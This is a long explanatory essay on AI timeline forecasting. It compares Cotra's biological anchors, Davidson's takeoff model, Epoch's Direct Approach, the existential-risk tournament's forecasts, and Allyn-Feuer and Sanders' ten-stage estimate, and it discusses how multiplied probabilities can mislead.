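OpenAI trained GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, with about 10²³ operations. The middle of Cotra's requirement distribution was around 10³⁵, twelve orders of magnitude higher. If effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year from 2020, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, it closes the gap in about 22 years, in 2042. If it grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, it closes the gap in about 12 years, in 2032.

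The figure of 3.6 is doubtful, though, because Alexander gives the same number for the observed growth in physical computation, before any gain from algorithms. Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, compares observed growth by a factor of about 12 a year with a factor of about 2.5 in Davidson's 2023 model, which shared much of Cotra's approach. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 also multiply to about 2.5, although she expected faster growth before then. At 2.5 a year, the gap closes after 30 years, in 2050, which is the median Cotra reported. The error in her growth rate was probably larger than Alexander's figures imply.

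Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow by about 30% a year, but Epoch later estimated that it was tripling every year. Correcting only that input raises Alexander's annual growth factor from 3.6 to 8.3, and the gap then closes in 13 years.

Cotra relied mainly on the OpenAI image-recognition result that Davidson also used, which implies that efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year. She then reduced this rate because researchers could work directly on improving an image benchmark, but not a transformative model that didn't exist yet, and because such a model might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. Both reasons were sensible, but the adjustment went in the wrong direction and accounts for about a third of her error. The rest came from relying on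 an old image test. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to improve, than on easy ones. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

The tripling is uncertain. Crox notes that Epoch had few data points, combined different evaluations and could not separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data. Some improvements may not carry over to later models.

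Cotra did better on money and hardware. Her spending forecast was somewhat too high, if Epoch is right that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train. But experienced forecasters were much further off. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to forecast several of the inputs to Cotra's model. The median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch estimates that GPT-4 had already cost $50 million in 2022. When Hadshar and the Institute put the tournament's forecasts into the model and left Cotra's anchors unchanged, its median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2090. In *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, Hadshar then judged that Cotra was closer to the truth than the tournament forecasters on most of the inputs. With Hadshar's own choice of inputs,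 the model gave a 53% probability of transformative AI by 2050.

### What the errors imply about the anchors

A commenter on Hadshar's post argued that the training requirement is by far the most important input, and that a distribution he found reasonable would give a median of about 2030 with everything else unchanged. Alexander thinks the choice of anchors matters little, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Removing all but the most plausible anchor barely changes the result. These claims are compatible, because removing extreme anchors on both sides leaves the middle of the distribution where it was, while shifting the whole distribution changes the date.

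The effect of the compute requirement on the forecast date depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, each order of magnitude takes two and a half years, so the 13 orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors make a difference of about 33 years. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, the difference is about 13 years. People who disagree widely about the requirement should therefore disagree less about dates than they would have in 2020, as long as the fast growth continues.

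This trend may not continue for long. Closing the gap of twelve orders of magnitude by 2032 would take a training run of very roughly 10³⁰ operations, with better algorithms closing the rest of the gap. Crox expects energy to become a serious constraint at about 10²⁹ operations, and chip production and data at about 10³⁰. He also thinks the cost will be hard to justify after about 2030 unless AI already seems very close to AGI.

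The growth so far also provides some evidence about the anchors. Growing by a factor of 10.7 a year for six years would take effective compute from GPT-3's 10²³ to more than 10²⁹ in 2026. This is above the median of the lifetime anchor, yet no AI system has changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That is evidence against the lifetime anchor, which had only 5% of the weight. At the same rate, the largest training runs would reach the short-horizon median in about 2029 and the medium-horizon median in about 2031. If they did and nothing transformative followed, anyone using Cotra's model would have to move a lot of weight to the higher anchors and to the possibility that all the anchors are too low.

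Alexander argues that METR's measurements have already ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not AGI. He seems to confuse the time a task takes a person, which METR measures, with Cotra's horizon, which is the time it takes to tell whether a change to the model during training helped. Predicting the next word has a short horizon in Cotra's sense, but a model that learned mostly that way may be able to do tasks that take people hours. The short-horizon anchor also requires around 10³² operations at 2020 efficiency, and no developer appears to have reached that yet.

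### Single numbers where Cotra needed ranges

Cotra used a wide distribution for the training requirement, but single best guesses for how fast prices would fall and algorithms would improve. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that this made the model overconfident. He also predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed, though he had two more years of data.

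By a rough calculation, using a distribution over growth rates would have raised Cotra's 18% probability by 2036. If growth were as fast as what followed, her weights would imply a probability of about 70%, even if growth slowed after 2030. If she had given growth that fast a one-in-five chance and kept her 18% for the other four-fifths of cases, her overall probability would have been about 28%. If she had also given a one-in-five chance to growth so slow that the probability was only 5%, the total would still have been about 26%.

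Extra uncertainty in both directions therefore raises the estimate for 2036, because slow growth can't reduce a low probability by much, but fast growth can increase it a lot. A reader who sees a low probability for an early date should check whether the modeller fixed any of the growth rates. Cotra let readers change her inputs and see the effect, but that helps only if they know which input to doubt. In this case, nostalgebraist had noticed that little research supported the figure for algorithms, but treated this as a side point to his argument about Moore's law.

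### Davidson's feedback loop

In Cotra's model, AI has no effect on the speed of AI research. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) also assumes that AGI requires a certain amount of effective compute, but makes progress in algorithms and hardware depend on how much research people and AI systems do.

Davidson's best guess was that training AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training an AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. He interpolated between these two points to estimate what AI could do before AGI. In his model, each increase in effective compute lets AI do more of the research that improves algorithms and chips, which increases effective compute again. Investment also rises once companies see how valuable AI has become. If effective compute grew by a steady factor of 2.5 a year, it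 would take ten years to grow 10,000-fold. With these feedbacks, AI in Davidson's model went from 20% to 100% of jobs in about three years, as Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*.

Alexander says this moved the median for AGI from 2053 to 2043. The change does not explain why Cotra's dates now look late, because Alexander thinks AI had barely begun to speed up its own development by February 2026. METR's later estimate for Anthropic suggests that this has changed. Epoch's 2025 GATE model has a similar design. AI Futures Project says GATE uses Cotra's method to set the training requirement and also models how automated research would bring the date forward.

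Crox updated Davidson's model by replacing the growth rates with Epoch's and reducing the training requirement for AGI from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations at 2022 efficiency. The dates are for AI that could do essentially every task people were paid to do in 2020.

| Growth in effective compute | Requirement of 10³⁶ | Requirement of 2 × 10³² |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's original rate, about 2.5 a year | About 2040 | 2032 |
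| Epoch's estimate, about 12 a year | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

Alexander attributes the recalculated date of 2030 to Epoch's growth figures, but these alone bring the date forward to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from the lower requirement, which has weaker evidence behind it. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 used about 10²⁷ operations of effective compute and could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He then used Davidson's assumption that going from automating 1% of tasks to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. METR's tests and Epoch's interviews with researchers suggested that the systems could do some useful research work, but they didn't establish that the share was 2.5%. Crox says that a figure of 0.25% or 15% would change the results substantially.

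His headline date of 2030 averages three scenarios, which he calculated separately to allow for slower growth in spending. The central scenario reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028. The aggressive one reaches it by the end of 2026, which now looks clearly wrong. The conservative one reaches it in about 2035, assuming that the 2024 systems could automate 1% of research tasks, that the remaining tasks are much harder, and that both hardware and algorithms improve much more slowly than Epoch's data suggest.

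These dates are for when AI *could* do the work, which Davidson defines as when organisations could profitably adapt to using it within a year if they made that a priority. Factories, robots and regulators might take much longer. Crox also leaves out any political decision to slow down, which he considers a major reason progress could be slower than the model predicts.

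## Epoch's scaling-law model run on forecasters' own inputs

With its Direct Approach, Epoch tried to estimate the training requirement from measurements of AI systems instead of from Cotra's biological anchors. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) asked how much computation it would take to train a language model whose writing an expert could not tell from a human's. They wanted a method that people could test before human-level AI arrives, and they thought the biological anchors could not be tested that early.

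### From prediction error to a training requirement

A language model predicts text one token at a time, and a token is about three-quarters of a word. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts on average. In 2022, DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and the other letters are constants. Such formulas are called scaling laws because they describe how performance changes with scale. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, since human writing is not fully predictable. The other two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow. Their sum is roughly the amount of evidence that each token gives an ideal judge trying to tell whether a human or the model wrote the text.

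Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built to test the formula, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With DeepMind's constants, the two terms add up to about 0.25 for this model. A judge who starts at even odds must reach odds of 9 to 1 to be 90% sure. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so at 0.25 per token she needs about nine tokens.

Real judges overlook most of the evidence that a model wrote a text. Epoch's median guess was that they need 53 times as much text as an ideal judge, or about 470 tokens of Chinchilla's output, which is less than a page. An average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. For a model to pass for a scientist over that length, each token must contain about a twelfth as much evidence as Chinchilla's tokens did. By the formula, ten times as much computation removes about 30% of the remaining evidence, so a twelvefold reduction takes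 seven tenfold increases. Chinchilla's training took about 6 × 10²³ operations, so the model would need about 6 × 10³⁰.

Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the amount of output a judge needs to recognise the model. If a grandmaster needed 250 moves on average to recognise a chess program, she could hardly ever do it within one game, because nearly all games end sooner. The program would then presumably play about as well as a grandmaster. For science, Epoch's range for the required k-performance was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The middle of that range, about 21,000 tokens or nearly four papers, gives roughly 3 × 10³⁴ operations by the same arithmetic.

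The method gives an upper estimate, because a system can be good at a task without doing it the way people do. A Go program, for example, can play superbly while making moves no human would. Epoch adjusted for this in July 2023, when the largest training runs were 10²⁵, by cutting the number of orders of magnitude between that size and its estimates by two-sevenths. This lowers 3 × 10³⁴ to about 6 × 10³¹.

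These results assume that a model whose output passes for an expert's is as competent as the expert. That assumption is safe in chess, where the moves are the whole task, but less safe in science, where a judge who reads a paper can't see whether anyone did the experiment. The formula was also fitted to internet text, and Epoch extends it to scientific writing and to training runs millions of times larger than those DeepMind measured.

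### The forecast and its weak points

Like Cotra, Epoch compared the requirement with the effective compute a project could afford, but it used ranges for the growth rates where she used single numbers. As in the brain-emulation model, the probability that the event happens by a given year is the share of random runs in which it has happened by then.

In the 2023 version of Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, the default inputs gave a 70% probability of transformative AI by 2050 and a median year of 2036. Epoch warned readers not to take these figures as its researchers' overall views. They show what follows if past trends continue. Epoch later raised its growth rates for spending and algorithms, and the page now gives 85% by 2050 and a median of 2029.

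The result depends heavily on how much text a model must produce to pass. By DeepMind's formula, ten times as much text takes about three million times as much computation. When Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) increased the required text tenfold, the median moved from 2033, the default in the version it used, to 2057. If human judges need only two to five times as much text as an ideal judge to recognize a model, models are much harder to pass off as human, and the median moves to 2076.

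The scaling law itself was also uncertain. In 2024 Epoch reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published graph and found that DeepMind's constants did not fit the data. Convergence Analysis put Epoch's corrected constants into a separate version of the calculation, which moved the median from 2054 to 2044.

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed experiments to narrow these ranges. Volunteers could reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it, which would measure how far people fall short of an ideal judge. Researchers could also use the method to estimate the computation needed to master chess or Go, then compare the estimates with the computation actually used. Until someone runs such experiments, the estimated training requirement will rely partly on an internal poll of Epoch's staff as well as on measurement.

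### The tournament's inputs

The forecasts that moved Cotra's median to about 2090 came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast threats to humanity and related trends, and rewarded them for persuading each other as well as for accuracy. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

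Two of the questions resembled inputs to Epoch's model. One asked how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024, 2030 and 2050. The other asked how much more efficiently developers could train an image classifier by 2024 and 2030. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar and the Institute turned the answers into a starting budget and two growth rates. They left everything else at Epoch's defaults, including the training requirement and the price of hardware.

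| Input | Epoch's default | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $60 million (2024) | $35 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34% to 91% | 6% to 20% | 6% to 11% |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times |

The forecasters expected a sharp slowdown. Some argued that training costs had stayed around $10 million for years, that Meta and Google were cutting budgets, and that developers were running short of text. One team predicted that GPT-4 would "likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla". Some doubted that algorithms could keep improving at a rate of 44-fold in seven years, and one team noticed that nobody was submitting entries to OpenAI's efficiency leaderboard.

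After the tournament, the Institute also asked participants directly for the probability of transformative AI by 2070. The next table shows their median answers in the last column and the output of Epoch's model in the others.

| Source of inputs | Median year | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 | Stated directly, by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 2036 | 70% | 76% | 80% | |
| Experts | 2052 | 49% | 65% | 74% | 16% |
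| Superforecasters | 2065 | 38% | 53% | 66% | 3.75% |

So the model gave superforecasters' inputs a probability 14 times as high as the one superforecasters stated. For experts the ratio was four.

The conversion was rough. The tournament's ranges run from the median 5th-percentile forecast to the median 95th-percentile forecast, while Epoch's are 80% intervals. Progress on image classifiers may be a poor guide to progress on language models. About a third of the experts who answered these questions worked in fields other than AI or existential risk. The model also returned slightly different figures each time, so Hadshar averaged five runs. None of these problems looks large enough to explain a 14-fold difference.

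More importantly, the forecasters supplied only part of the model. At 8.7% annual growth, the middle of the superforecasters' range, the cost of the largest training run rises from $35 million to only about $1.6 billion in 2070. The model still gives 53%, largely because of Epoch's assumptions about hardware and the training requirement. A superforecaster could stand by all her own inputs and still reject the 53% because she thinks Epoch's training requirement is far too low.

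### Obstacles the model leaves out

In Epoch's model, transformative AI arrives in the first year that someone can afford to train it. The model leaves out the possibility that a government forbids the training run, a war destroys the chip factories, or the finished system writes good papers but does poor research. A forecaster who accounted for these possibilities would give a lower probability than the model.

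They would have to be very likely, though. If fast enough growth can't happen without the computation, superforecasters' answers imply only about a 7% chance (3.75% divided by 53%) that the rest follows in time, even if the computation is affordable by 2070. The same calculation gives 25% for experts. Several moderate doubts can multiply to something as low as 7%. For example, a superforecaster might give a 50% chance that enough computation produces the system, 50% that companies then deploy it widely by 2070, and 30% that the economy then takes off, which comes to 7.5%.

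If this explanation is right, the forecasters don't need to change their stated beliefs. Instead, the model's output should be multiplied by the probability of overcoming the obstacles it omits. This adjustment could count some obstacles twice. For example, some teams gave the shortage of training text as a reason to expect lower spending, so that shortage has already reduced the 53%.

### AGI and explosive growth

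The survey defined transformative AI by economic growth, asking for the probability of a year in which world GDP exceeds 115% of the highest level in any earlier year. At that rate the world economy would double every five years. Epoch's model instead calculates when someone could afford to train a system that writes like a scientist, and such a system could exist for decades without such rapid growth.

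Another tournament question provides a check on how much this matters. It asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, which is much closer to what Epoch's model estimates.

| | Model output by 2050 | AGI by 2050 | Model output by 2100 | AGI by 2100 | 15% growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 49% | 45.5% | 74% | 85% | 19% |
| Superforecasters | 38% | 20.5% | 66% | 75% | 2.75% |

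Running Epoch's model on forecasters' own inputs removes most of the conflict between its results and their direct forecasts. Experts' direct forecast for AGI by 2050 is close to the model's result from their inputs, while superforecasters' is about half the model's. For 2100, however, both groups give AGI a higher probability than the model gives transformative AI.

The forecasters' doubt is therefore mainly about growth. Dividing the last two columns suggests that, given AGI by 2100, superforecasters see about a 4% chance of 15% growth by then, and experts about 22%. These are close to the 7% and 25% calculated above, although they come from a different question about AI. The agreement is only suggestive, because dividing medians gives only an approximate result and only about 30 superforecasters and 15 experts answered the question about Bostrom.

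To the extent that different definitions explain the gap, neither number has to change. The 53% is about when AI will be able to do scientific research and the 3.75% is about explosive growth, so neither should be quoted in place of the other. The superforecasters' 4% still needs a defence. They might think that regulation, factories and physical experiments would hold growth down for decades after AGI, or they might have found 15% growth absurd.

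### Whether the beliefs fit together

People who answer questions one at a time can easily give conflicting answers. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of 15% growth by 2100 was 2.75%. In the later survey, their median for the same event by 2070 was 3.75%, although an event can't be less likely by 2100 than by 2070. They may have changed their minds between the two, or most of them may have meant only "very unlikely" by both figures.

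A group's medians can also conflict even if each member's beliefs are consistent, because the people near the median on spending may not be the ones near the median on growth. At least one forecaster did connect the two subjects, and gave astronomical figures for future training runs because they thought AI might cause an economic explosion. Such connections don't appear in group medians, and readers can't tell from the published figures how many individuals contradicted themselves.

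If an individual's beliefs do conflict, she has to change at least one, but logic alone doesn't determine which. Suppose a superforecaster accepts the 53% and gives a 40% chance of 15% growth by 2070 if the computation is affordable by then. Together, these commit her to at least a 21% chance of such growth. She can raise her 3.75% forecast to at least 21%, decide that 40% was too high, or reject Epoch's training requirement. She should give up whichever belief she has the weakest reasons for. For many people that will be the 3.75%, since few have thought much about economies growing at 15% a year. But Epoch's requirement is based on an internal poll, so it isn't a strong reason to abandon a considered view.

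The simplest way to tell these explanations apart would be to ask each forecaster for the missing conditional probability and for her own estimate of the training requirement. If she puts the probability at 7%, her beliefs are consistent, and the remaining question is whether 7% is reasonable. An answer of 40% would mean her beliefs are inconsistent. It would also help to show her the model's output and record which number she revises.

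### How the tournament's forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The AI results are the most lopsided in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
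|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On each line the experts gave the outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters. All four outcomes largely reflect one surprise about how fast language models would improve, so it would be wrong to multiply the four ratios, which would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views about long-term risk.

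The forecasts used as inputs to Epoch's model were also poor. If spending on the largest training run grew 8.7% a year from $35 million, it would not reach the estimated cost of GPT-4.5 until about 2053. Epoch's later estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year lies outside both groups' ranges, though it doesn't concern image classifiers. In *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, Hadshar was inclined to ignore the tournament's spending forecasts when choosing inputs for Cotra's model. Across the resolved questions, even the median of the participants' forecasts did not clearly beat an algorithm that simply extrapolated the current trend. This supports using Epoch's method to forecast the next few years, but not to forecast as far as 2070.

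These errors are evidence that the forecasters expected AI to improve too slowly, but they are almost no evidence about whether AGI would make the economy grow by 15% a year. Replacing the forecasters' inputs with Epoch's 2023 defaults raises the model's output for 2070 to 76%. If superforecasters kept their 7% probability for everything that has to follow, their probability of 15% growth by 2070 would rise only from 3.75% to about 5%, and the experts' from 16% to about 19%. Both should rise somewhat further, because earlier AGI leaves more time before 2070. A much larger change would have to come from evidence about growth itself. Some may come from the questions that resolve in 2030, including those on labour-force participation in rich countries and the share of American GDP from software and information services.

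## A ten-stage product that gives less than 1% by 2043

Several moderate doubts can multiply into a very low probability, as they may have done for the superforecasters. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten probabilities and got 0.4%. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges had put the probability at roughly 10% to 45%. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had studied semiconductor physics and won prizes in forecasting competitions.

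Their result applies only to the years up to 2043. They thought AGI was likely in the long run, and the same ten stages gave them a 41% probability by 2100.

### What would count

The contest question was about AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took human cost to mean $25 an hour, including computation, a share of the training cost and a robot body where the job needs one. This is generous, since about 90% of the world's workers earned less. But they also required the systems to be working on a large scale by 2043, although the contest's wording covers only what AI could be trained to do.

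Under this definition, a machine as intelligent as a person would not qualify if it cost too much to run, even if it could advise governments and write well-cited scientific papers. The endpoint in Cotra's and Epoch's models comes much earlier, when someone can afford to train the system. A low probability in this model is therefore compatible with a much higher one in theirs.

### The ten stages

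Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier stages have succeeded. The third column doubles the odds at every stage. For example, 60% is odds of 3 to 2, which double to 3 to 1, or 75%.

| Stage | By 2043 | With odds doubled | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 75% | 85% |
| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | 57% | Not needed |
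| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 28% | 75% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 63% | 99% |
| Regulation does not delay it too long | 70% | 82% | 90% |
| AI systems do not cause or advise a delay | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| War does not delay it too long | 70% | 82% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not delay it too long | 90% | 95% | 95% |
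| Economic depressions do not delay it too long | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| **All stages** | **0.4%** | **3.3%** | **41%** |

The running-cost stage lowers the product most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, about 100,000 times Cotra's figure. They based this partly on a study in which imitating a single brain cell took an artificial network of about 1,000 units. On 2023 chips, this much computation would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour, so costs would have to fall by a factor of about 100,000.

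They expected better chips to provide one or two of the five. The rest would have to come from AI that needs far less computation than a brain. They gave a 10% chance to each of ten levels of computation that AI might need, from at most a hundred-thousandth of a brain's to at least 100,000 times a brain's. Combining these with five possible levels of chip improvement, they found a 16% chance that AI would be cheap enough.

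The 16% figure depends on how borderline cases are counted. The levels are a factor of ten apart, and several combinations come out at exactly $25 an hour. The arithmetic gives 16% only if these count as too expensive. Counting them as cheap enough would raise the stage's probability to about 25% and the whole product to 0.6%.

The model includes a learning stage because learning by trial and error takes time. People acquire most skills this way, and an AI chef that bakes a hundred soufflés one after another, improving the recipe each time, can't do it any faster than a human chef. If AI had to learn every profession like this, it would need 20 or 30 years of training after someone invented the algorithms. To learn faster, it would need another method, such as realistic simulations, recordings of people at work, or many copies that practise at once and share what they learn.

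The paper gave equal weight to seven possible levels of need for chips and power, ranging from fewer than 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) to more than a billion. It estimated the chance of producing enough at each level, and the average was 46%.

Most of the remaining stages rest on judgements about politics and disasters. The figure for war, for example, combines a 40% chance of a severe war with a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past 2043. The paper treats a Chinese invasion of Taiwan as the most likely cause of such a delay, because Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips.

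### How errors multiply

The geometric mean of the ten probabilities is about 58%. If it were 79%, the product would be 10%, and if it were 93%, the product would be 50%. Modest differences at each stage can therefore change the forecast from less than 1% to 50%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to substitute their own numbers and predict that they will struggle to reach 10%. Even if all the software and political stages were certain, the three remaining stages would multiply to only 4.4%. They take this as a sign that their conclusion is robust. But making some stages certain only tests for large errors in those stages, and a smaller error that affects every stage can matter just as much. Doubling the odds at every stage raises the product eightfold, to 3.3%, and quadrupling them raises it to about 14%.

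The result also depends on whether errors at different stages are related. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that all ten odds are right, that all are half what they should be, or that all are twice what they should be. The corrected products are then 0.4%, 3.3% and 0.02%, which average 1.2%, about three times the original estimate. If she thinks each stage might be wrong by the same amounts but independently of the others, the average stays at about 0.4%.

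Some errors are probably shared, because several stages depend on when the key algorithms arrive. If researchers invent them in 2030 instead of 2038, there are eight more years for AI to learn jobs and for companies to build factories, and less time for a war to interrupt the work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recognise this. They assumed that success by 2043 would probably come in the last few years, and they advise readers who expect it within five or ten years to substantially lower their estimates of the risks of war, pandemic and depression.

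AI that speeds up research would also help at several stages at once, as in Davidson's feedback loop. The authors thought this unlikely to change their estimate much. Steam engines helped people mine coal for more steam engines, and computers help engineers design better computers, but neither led to sudden explosive growth. They also argued that chip factories and power stations take years to build, however clever the designer. That is a good reason to doubt that AI would quickly scale up production, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would speed up progress in algorithms.

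### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. He gave each stage a 50% chance, for an overall probability of about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky later used this forecast as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman 2016) quotes his description, which identifies three problems.

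One problem is that people fail to assume that the earlier stages have succeeded. Anyone who had watched Trump survive five stages would have learned that he was a much stronger candidate than Silver thought, so 50% would have been too low for the sixth. Yudkowsky thinks people find it hard to adjust enough when they only imagine the earlier successes. The reader who was unsure about all ten of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's odds would have to make the same kind of adjustment. If the first five stages succeeded, her probability that all the odds should be doubled would rise from one-third to 83%, so she should be more optimistic about the rest.

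Another problem is that people are reluctant to give probabilities close to one. Ten stages at 80% each give a product of 11%, while ten at 98% give 82%. Someone who gives every uncertain stage 80% because it feels suitably modest can therefore make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

The last problem is that a stage may be unnecessary, because there is another way to reach the outcome. The product is then the probability that every stage happens, which is lower than the probability of the outcome.

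### Is it a fallacy?

Multiplying the stages is valid. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and the same holds for ten. Several people have therefore objected to the name, since it suggests that the method is wrong when only the inputs can be.

Yudkowsky had cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death, would lead to their revival, and had called it ridiculous. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier stages, as he had explained in a footnote, and that he knew of no other route to revival likely enough to matter. He also denied looking for a low answer, saying he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up.

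He conceded that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough, which he thought was a reason to take such forecasts less seriously. An early version of his list had so many categories for "other" problems that these alone gave a 75% chance of failure. He later corrected this. But he thought breaking a large question into stages usually helps, because it makes people think about steps they would otherwise forget.

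His best evidence is that businesses often estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something by multiplying the share who complete each step. He says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can count how many people reach each step and how many of them go on to the next, so it measures the conditional probabilities directly. Nobody has similar data on worlds that invented AGI algorithms and then tried to build enough chips, so the example supports multiplying the probabilities more than it supports anyone's ability to estimate them.

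### Did Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make these mistakes?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider whether their framework is a trick, and admit that multiplying ten uncertain factors almost guarantees a low number. They reply that they described the stages generally enough to cover different technical routes, and that they estimated each stage's probability assuming success at the earlier ones. For example, they expected companies to build chip factories much faster in a world where AGI already existed. They also thought governments in that world would be more likely to regulate AI and to go to war over it, so assuming earlier success does not always raise the later probabilities.

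They offer the 41% for 2100 as further evidence that the framework can return high numbers, and it does show that a long list of stages doesn't always give a tiny result. But they reached 41% partly by dropping the learning stage and setting chip production to 99%, which was easy to do with so much time before 2100. The 41% is therefore weak evidence about whether they were too cautious in the harder case of 2043.

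The production stage suggests that the estimates do not always take earlier success fully into account. The earlier stages already require AI labour to cost less than $25 an hour to run. At the paper's figures for the price of computation and the number of chips per wafer, a trillion hours of such labour a year could pay for only about 20 million wafers. More would be needed only if training took far more chips than running, and the labour would then cost more than $25 an hour with training included. If AI that is cheap to run would probably also be fairly cheap to train, the three highest levels of wafer need could be dropped, which would raise the stage's probability from 46% to 79% and the product to 0.7%.

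A commenter asked what the 60% for algorithms meant, given that later stages covered learning speed and running cost. Sanders replied that the remaining 40% was the chance of not having algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computation. But algorithms that can learn in a realistic time have already overcome much of the obstacle in the learning stage. To the extent that the two stages overlap, the product counts the same difficulty twice. Removing the learning stage would raise the product to 1%.

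The commenter also thought the estimate for the learning stage was too pessimistic. People learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years, and can learn to use an unfamiliar machine in tens of hours. Thousands of copies of an AI system could practise at once, and the commenter expected this to shorten the process at least tenfold. Sanders answered that copies don't help much when feedback from the real world is slow. He said self-driving cars had practised for years, including in simulations, and still learned more slowly than teenagers. He added that AGI invented in 2038 would have only about four years to learn everything. He was open to a figure higher than 40%, but said Allyn-Feuer was more doubtful.

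They also disagreed about whether strength in one area could make up for weakness in another. If five relay runners each have an even chance of beating their own average time, the chance that all five do so is about 3%, but the team has roughly an even chance of beating its average total, because a fast runner can make up for a slow one. The commenter thought the paper was estimating something like the 3%. This criticism is unfair to the running-cost stage, where the paper allows for efficient algorithms compensating for slow progress in chips, and the commenter withdrew part of it after reading that section. The criticism is stronger for the list of stages as a whole, because AI that needed very little computation, for instance, would be cheaper to run and would also need fewer chips and power stations.

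Sanders thought it was bolder to claim that algorithms for AGI and rapid self-improvement were both very likely than to give such a low estimate. None of the ten probabilities was extreme, and he attributed their low product to honest uncertainty about each one. This is reasonable as long as his uncertainties are largely separate. If they mostly come from one question, such as how quickly AI will improve, multiplying the probabilities counts that question several times.

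### What reviewers' answers show about correlation

There is a little evidence that people who give a high probability at one stage tend to give high ones at others. A report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of an AI takeover by multiplying the probabilities of six stages, and several reviewers supplied their own numbers. A blogger later calculated the correlation between the reviewers' answers for each pair of stages, and 13 of the 15 correlations were positive.

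If each of the 15 correlations were as likely to be negative as positive, and all were independent, so many positive results would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. But they are not independent, because they all come from the same few people. One or two reviewers with generally high or low answers could make most of them positive. The blogger also had to divide one reviewer's combined answers equally among several stages, which may have increased the correlations, and warned readers to put almost no trust in the significance test.

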